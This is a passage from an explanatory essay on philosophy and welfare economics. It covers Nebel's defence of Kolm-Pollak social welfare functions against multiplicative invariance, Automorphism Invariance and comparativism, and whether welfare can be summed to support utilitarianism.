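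Because welfare has no natural unit, the first operation cannot matter. Multiplicative invariance implies that the second cannot matter either, which the argument does not support. Adler asked what information about welfare there could be beyond levels, differences and ratios. Nebel can reply that none is needed, because the second operation changes the levels and differences themselves. Adler could still insist that only ratios matter (and one might doubt that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number makes a real difference at all), but that does not follow from welfare's having a ratio scale.

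Nebel makes the same point with trees. Ann and Bob each plant two trees that are 1 m tall and double in height every year, and each wants the greater average height. Ann lets one of hers grow for one year and the other for two, so they reach 2 m and 4 m, an average of 3 m. Bob lets both of his grow for a year and nine months, so they reach about 3.4 m and he wins. Now suppose that all of these periods are twelve times as long. Ann's trees grow for 12 and 24 years and Bob's for 21, and Ann has a much greater average because one of her trees is almost 17,000 km tall.

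The height of a tree after time t should be written as 2^(t/1 year) m, because t divided by one year is the same number whatever unit we use for t. If we write 2^t m instead, whether Bob wins appears to depend on whether we count in years or in months, where Bob's year and nine months becomes 21 and Ann's periods become 12 and 24. Nobody would conclude from this that the year must be the correct unit of time, or that trees can't grow exponentially. Nebel compares Adler's rejection of Kolm-Pollak SWFs to insisting "from the armchair" that nothing can grow or decay exponentially because time has only a ratio scale.

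λ might seem to bring back a natural unit of welfare, since the util looks special if λ is 1 per util. In *Ethics without Numbers*, Nebel answers that the util is special only relative to the number e, which we could replace with another base. In base 2, the same SWF would divide each person's welfare by about 0.69 utils instead of 1 util, and the ranking would be identical. Similarly, trees that double every year also grow tenfold about every 3.3 years, and neither period is the natural unit of time. The ratio of someone's welfare to any of these amounts is a single, non-arbitrary number, but that doesn't give welfare an absolute scale, just as the ratio between the masses of two rocks doesn't give mass one.

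### What the constants cost

A more serious worry is that we have no independent reason to believe in such constants. Nebel raises this worry himself, citing Skow, and grants that needing them may be a disadvantage of an SWF. Other things being equal, we should prefer a simpler theory.

Nebel replies that physicists accept constants of this kind when their best theory needs them. To find the gravitational force between two bodies, we multiply their masses and divide by the square of the distance between them. The result is in units of mass squared over length squared, so we also multiply by the gravitational constant, whose units convert the result into units of force. Nebel thinks that if our most ethically attractive SWF needs a constant, that may be reason enough to accept one. He concedes that we cannot be as confident of any SWF as we are of a physical law. He claims only that it would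 be unreasonable to reject an attractive SWF purely because it contains a dimensional constant.

The analogy is weaker in one respect than this suggests. Physicists can measure the gravitational constant in a laboratory, while the only obvious way to settle the value of λ is to consult our judgments about particular distributions. But under the Kolm-Pollak formula, λ determines how much one of two equally well-off people can lose before no gain to the other could make up for it. The limit is about 0.69 utils if λ is 1 per util, and about 6.9 utils if λ is 0.1 per util. We might have at least rough views about what that limit should be.

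Including the units also adds no new constants. Critical-level utilitarians always had a critical level, and Kolm-Pollak SWFs always had a parameter that determines how much priority the worse off get. Nebel suggests that their proponents may have overlooked that parameter's dimension. Atkinson SWFs have such a parameter too, though theirs has no units. So if simplicity favors Atkinson SWFs over Kolm-Pollak SWFs, it can't be because Atkinson SWFs have fewer parameters.

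### How the mistake may have arisen

If the mistake is as simple as forgetting the units, it is surprising that so many economists made it. One of Nebel's two conjectures about why they did is that the literature grew out of work on ordinal welfare, where units would have been misleading because 2 utils wouldn't be twice as much as 1 util. This would explain the habit without justifying it, since even a level on the Mohs scale, which is ordinal, is a level of hardness rather than a number.

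The other conjecture is that economists were influenced by something like a principle that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under Luce's "principle of theory construction", when a law relates one measured quantity to another, an admissible rescaling of the first should lead to an admissible rescaling of the second. If both have ratio scales, changing the unit of the first should at most change the unit of the second. Power laws, such as the square root, satisfy this condition, but exponential laws do not, because rescaling w changes e^(−w) by a factor that depends on w.

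If the principle applied to welfare without exception, it would favor Atkinson's powers over Kolm and Pollak's exponentials, much as multiplicative invariance does. But Luce exempted laws that contain dimensional constants. In 1962 he wrote that scientists must either make do with "a very few possible types of laws" or include "dimensional parameters" in their laws.

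## Is the answer decisive, and what does it leave utilitarians to explain?

Nebel's answer depends on everyone's having twice as much welfare being really different from our using a unit half the size. Someone could argue that it isn't, because the only facts about how well off people are compare one life with another, such as the fact that Bob is four times as well off as Ann. Doubling everyone's welfare in every outcome would not change these facts. "Everyone has twice the welfare" would then be a new description of the same situation, which would give us no reason to change the ranking of outcomes.

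Comparativists about mass hold a similar view. They think it is impossible for everything to have twice its actual mass, because all facts about mass are facts about how the masses of objects compare. In *Ethics without Numbers*, Nebel cites Shamik Dasgupta's 2013 work as an influential source for this view. In the review essay, Nebel stays neutral on the question because he suspects that any good account of quantities could do what his argument needs. In the later paper, he takes the objection more seriously and grants that it seems to "get at the heart of the issue".

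### A more general principle

Nebel states the objection precisely using automorphisms. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves every relation in it. If welfare has a ratio scale, replacing each level with the level twice as high is an automorphism. Higher levels stay higher, and if one level is the sum of two others, its double is the sum of their doubles. If welfare is only ordinal, any replacement that keeps the levels in the same order is an automorphism.

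Automorphism Invariance then requires that if an automorphism turns one assignment of welfare levels into another, the outcomes have the same ranking under both. The principle requires multiplicative invariance on a ratio scale and, on an interval scale, the stricter condition that led to average utilitarianism.

Automorphism Invariance rules out any SWF that singles out a particular level of welfare, even one that uses only the order of the levels. Suppose welfare is only ordinal, though comparable between people. One rule favors the outcome in which more people are above some level θ, and breaks ties in favor of the worst off. This rule violates the principle because an order-preserving replacement of welfare levels can move someone from one side of θ to the other. Nebel compares the rule to a rock collector who wants only rocks above a certain level on the Mohs scale, and who isn't thereby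 treating the scale as more than ordinal. So the principle needs some support beyond the claim that welfare has a particular kind of scale.

Comparativism might provide that support, but it doesn't imply multiplicative invariance by itself. Suppose the possible outcomes are (2, 2), (1, 4), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). A comparativist can agree that Ann is ten times as well off in (2, 2) as in (0.2, 0.2), since this compares one outcome with another. So comparativism allows ranking (2, 2) above (1, 4) but (0.1, 0.4) above (0.2, 0.2), as the Kolm-Pollak SWF does. It only forbids these rankings from changing when welfare in all four outcomes is multiplied by the same factor.

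Nebel's derivation also needs the assumption that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the welfare in those two. We can then consider each pair separately, and the second pair is the first scaled down. A comparativist could reject this assumption and let the whole range of outcomes determine how much priority the worse off get. But then adding a terrible option that nobody would choose might change which of the others is best, as it did when we moved the zero to the worst available level.

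### Could we tell the difference?

One argument for Automorphism Invariance is epistemic. We seem to find out how well off someone is only by comparison with other people or other outcomes, so we could never tell whether everyone had the welfare we think they have or twice as much. If the correct ranking depended on which was true, we could never know that ranking.

Nebel replies that he sees no reason why we must be able to know it, and that we could still know part of it. For example, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better however much welfare people have. But we couldn't make the comparisons for which we most need an SWF, those in which a large gain to someone better off competes with a smaller loss to someone worse off. The Kolm-Pollak SWF with λ at 1 per util ranks (2, 2) above (1, 3) at any multiple of those levels, but its ranking of (2, 2) and (1, 4)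 depends on the multiple.

His other reply is better. He rejects the argument's assumption that we must learn how much welfare everyone has before we can apply the SWF. We may be able to judge directly that one outcome is better than another, even if the welfare in them explains why. Suppose we are confident that a certain gain to someone with a life like Bob's would not justify a certain loss to someone with a life like Ann's. We can then infer something about how λ relates to lives like theirs. With enough judgments of this kind, we could apply the SWF without knowing how much welfare those lives contain in any absolute sense.

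The metaphysical argument goes further, to the conclusion that there is nothing here to know. If we could never distinguish two assignments of welfare that differ by a uniform doubling, perhaps they are the same assignment. Nebel gives three replies.

He first points out that comparativists about mass rely on the laws of physics to show that doubling every mass would be undetectable, and whether it would be depends on what those laws are. Under Newton's law of gravitation, doubling every mass without changing any distance or the gravitational constant would double the acceleration of falling bodies. In ethics, the "laws" are the principles for ranking outcomes, and the two sides disagree about these principles. If a Kolm-Pollak SWF is correct, uniformly doubling welfare can reverse a ranking, so we can't assume in advance that it would make no difference. The argument is therefore partly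 circular, though this gives no independent reason to think that absolute levels of welfare exist.

Nebel also holds that possibilities can differ even if we can't distinguish them. We may be unable to tell whether there is an external world or only an evil demon producing the appearance of one, but we don't conclude that these possibilities are the same. A comparativist could respond that we can at least say how they differ, since only one of them contains trees and houses, whereas we seem able to say how the doubled world differs only by repeating that everyone has twice as much welfare. On Nebel's preferred view, levels of welfare are abstract entities and people in the doubled world have different ones, but a comparativist would not accept that view.

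Finally, Nebel suggests that assignments of welfare could represent what might be true for all we know, rather than what is metaphysically possible. Someone who doesn't know chemistry may wonder whether water is H₂O, even though it could not have been anything else. Similarly, we might not know which of two assignments is correct even if only one of them is possible. This suggestion helps against someone who thinks that people have absolute levels of welfare that could not have been different. It does less against a comparativist who thinks there are no absolute levels, because on that view there is no fact for us to be ignorant of.

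### How much is symmetry worth?

Nebel concludes that the case for Automorphism Invariance is not decisive. He concedes, however, that other things being equal we should prefer SWFs that satisfy the principle, because they are simpler. They need no special levels and no welfare facts that we might be unable to detect.

Nebel also describes a violation that nobody should accept. Suppose welfare is only ordinal and we can't compare it between people. A rule could still assign a number to each of Ann's and Bob's welfare levels and add the numbers up. If it assigned 1, 2 and 3 to three of Ann's levels and 10, 20 and 30 to three of Bob's, then moving Bob up one level would outweigh moving Ann down two. But there would be no fact about how large either change was. He compares this to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches.

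This rule needs as many special levels as there are levels of welfare, while a Kolm-Pollak SWF needs one constant. Nebel thinks the first case doesn't show that there can't be any special levels. He doesn't say how many would be too many, so presumably we have to weigh the added complexity against how plausible the SWF's rankings are.

Symmetry might deserve more weight if it also solved problems. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, argues for a related principle about risk partly on these grounds. Under this principle, the ranking of two gambles stays the same if we replace all their possible outcomes with others whose values are uniformly shifted or stretched. (Under a companion principle, turning the values upside down reverses the ranking.) Suppose that Coal is a quarter of the way from Death to Heaven in value and Cake is halfway. If Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia have the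 same relative spacing, then gambles over them must have the same ranking as the corresponding gambles over Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven.

Like Nebel, Goodsell distinguishes replacing the outcomes from changing the numbers that represent them. We can shift or stretch the numbers by a theorem of decision theory. The principle about replacing outcomes is an additional axiom, and Goodsell proves that a standard set of axioms neither implies it nor rules it out. One reason to accept it is that a theory that violated it would have to make some unrecognized feature of outcomes relevant. Another is that, with its companion principle, it determines the value of gambles that ordinary expected utility theory can't evaluate.

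One such gamble pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value would be −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. But the gamble is equivalent to a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the same gamble with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the gamble were worth more than −1/2, the multiplied version would be worth less than 1. The whole gamble would then be worth less than the average of −2 and 1, which is −1/2, contradicting the assumption. A value below −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so the gamble must be worth exactly −1/2.

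This isn't an argument for multiplicative invariance, because stretching the value of whole outcomes is different from multiplying each person's welfare. With a critical level of 5, for example, the distribution (10) has a value of 5. An outcome with twice that value is (15), whereas doubling the person's welfare gives (20). A critical-level utilitarian can therefore accept Goodsell's principles and still reject multiplicative invariance. Goodsell's principles and multiplicative invariance share the idea that only certain relations between values should matter, and Goodsell's results show that this idea can be fruitful in at least one area.

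### Adding welfare without numbers

*Ethics without Numbers* drops the review essay's assumption that we can add and divide amounts of welfare. Nebel starts with the levels of welfare themselves and then specifies how they are related. The levels might only be ordered, or the differences between them might be ordered too, or there might also be a way of combining two levels into a third.

Measurement theorists call this last operation concatenation. We concatenate two rods by laying them end to end. If we add the same third rod to the end of each, the longer one still makes the longer combination. It also doesn't matter how we group three rods, and enough copies of a short rod will exceed any long one. Given these conditions and a complete, consistent ordering of the rods by length, we can assign numbers so that the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts. Only the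 unit is then arbitrary, because zero must be assigned to whatever makes no difference when we add it to something else.

Concatenation also gives meaning to ratios that are not whole numbers. If three copies of one life are as good as two copies of another, the first life is two-thirds as good as the second. When no whole numbers of copies match exactly, we can approximate the ratio as closely as we like. The Kolm-Pollak SWF needs only the ratio of each person's welfare to some fixed level.

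Addition is still only one way to represent concatenation. Suppose we replace each number n with 2ⁿ, so that levels of 1, 2 and 3 utils become 2, 4 and 8. Combining the first two levels gives the third, as before, but now we multiply their numbers instead of adding them. A utilitarian can therefore rank distributions by the product of the new numbers:

| | One person at 3 utils | Two people at 1 util each |
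|---|---|---|
| Sum of the usual numbers | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Product of the new numbers | 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Product after multiplying each new number by 10 | 80 | 20 × 20 = 400 |

The first two rows express the same utilitarian ranking. In the last row, multiplying everyone's number by 10 reverses the ranking, because on this scale that adds about 3.3 utils to each life instead of multiplying its welfare. To make everyone twice as well off, we would have to square the numbers, giving 64 and 16, which preserves the ranking. So even utilitarianism satisfies multiplicative invariance, understood as a condition on numbers, only if we use addition to represent concatenation. This is another reason to state such conditions in terms of welfare itself.

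### What is the sum of two people's welfare?

Utilitarians need an operation on welfare like laying rods end to end. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel considers several candidates and finds that each depends on controversial claims about what is good for people.

We could add welfare by joining segments of lives. The sum of your welfare and mine would be the welfare of someone whose life began with a segment as good as your whole life and continued with one as good as mine. But this works only if the order of the segments doesn't matter, and many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain equally good parts. This method also implies that a long enough life of barely worthwhile moments would be better than any wonderful life of finite length.

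We could instead put whole lives side by side in a population. We then need to say what increases as the population grows. If it is the goodness of the population, we have assumed that total utilitarianism is correct, though many people who reject that view still want to talk about total welfare. If it is the amount of welfare the population contains, we have assumed what we were trying to explain, because not every quantity adds up when things are combined. A pile of feathers doesn't contain more density than an anvil, however large the pile is. If it is how good things are for the people in the population, the number of people doesn't seem to matter in the right way. When everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another, things are better for the people in the first, however many people are in the second.

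A third possibility, which Nebel uses to illustrate concatenation in *Ethics without Numbers*, is living one life after another. This does not require welfare to add up within a life. But on some theories of personal identity, nobody could live two lives. It also implies that anyone with a good life would be better off living it again and again, though some of us might reasonably prefer a different life that is equally good. The order of the lives may also matter, since it seems especially bad for someone to spend one life working for justice and the next, as a despicable person, ruining everything they achieved in the first.

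Nebel's most elaborate proposal combines the basic facts that make a life good or bad for someone, such as being happy at a certain time. If two facts together create a further good, as when happiness follows success in a long project, that good counts as a separate fact. We then look for equally good facts that don't interact and could all be true of one person. This avoids many of the earlier problems, but it assumes that we can find such facts for any number of people. That is doubtful if the most important goods depend on how the parts of a life fit together. Nebel ends up unsure whether the sum of welfare exists.

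If no level of welfare is the absence of welfare, utilitarians can still add gains and losses when the same people exist in both outcomes. To compare populations of different sizes, they could choose a level and add up how far each person is above or below it. But calling that level zero doesn't make it the absence of welfare, just as 0°C isn't the absence of temperature. On an interval scale, this kind of utilitarianism would treat one level as special, so it would violate Automorphism Invariance too.

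This again raises Nebel's question of why other levels couldn't matter if one does. Fixing the numbers for two levels leaves only one admissible scale, just as setting water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100 determines the rest of the Celsius scale. So someone who avoids average utilitarianism by choosing a zero can't easily object to critical levels and thresholds for singling out further levels.

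### From adding welfare to utilitarianism

Kenneth Arrow once said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, assumes that there is, and asks what else would establish classical, or total, utilitarianism. He also assumes that we can compare welfare between people and that we can join outcomes together, for example by imagining one period of history followed by another. He then proves that classical utilitarianism is the only view that satisfies four conditions:

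- If one outcome is better than another for everyone, it is better.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the lives in them compare, including the ratios between them.
- For a fixed population, it doesn't matter who has which life.
- The ranking of outcomes itself satisfies the conditions for concatenation, as the ranking of rods by length does.

The proof first shows that adding a person with zero welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. We can therefore compare populations of different sizes by adding zeros to the smaller population's list of welfare levels. The fourth condition then implies that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of people's welfare, and the third condition makes the weights equal. Comparisons of welfare between people are essential, because without them versions of the first, second and fourth conditions imply that one person's welfare determines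 the whole ranking.

Prioritarians have good reason to reject the fourth condition. In the earlier choice between giving Ann and Bob 1 unit each and giving Bob alone 3 units, the sum of square roots is higher if both benefit, assuming neither has any welfare so far. But if Ann received 8 units in an earlier period, the choice is between (9, 1), with a total of 4, and (8, 3), with a total of about 4.56, so benefiting Bob alone is better. Under the fourth condition, the earlier period cannot make this difference, but a prioritarian who cares about whole lives will say that it should, because Ann is now much better off than Bob. Nebel regards it as an open question whether the condition is true.

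Multiplicative invariance also appears in this paper, but as a consequence of the framework rather than an axiom. The framework represents welfare only by comparisons between lives, so doubling everyone's welfare in every outcome leaves its description of the situation unchanged. The second condition then extends this to each pair of outcomes, as in the argument from comparativism. A defender of Kolm-Pollak SWFs would object to the framework before reaching the fourth condition, because the framework cannot represent how much welfare people have relative to λ.
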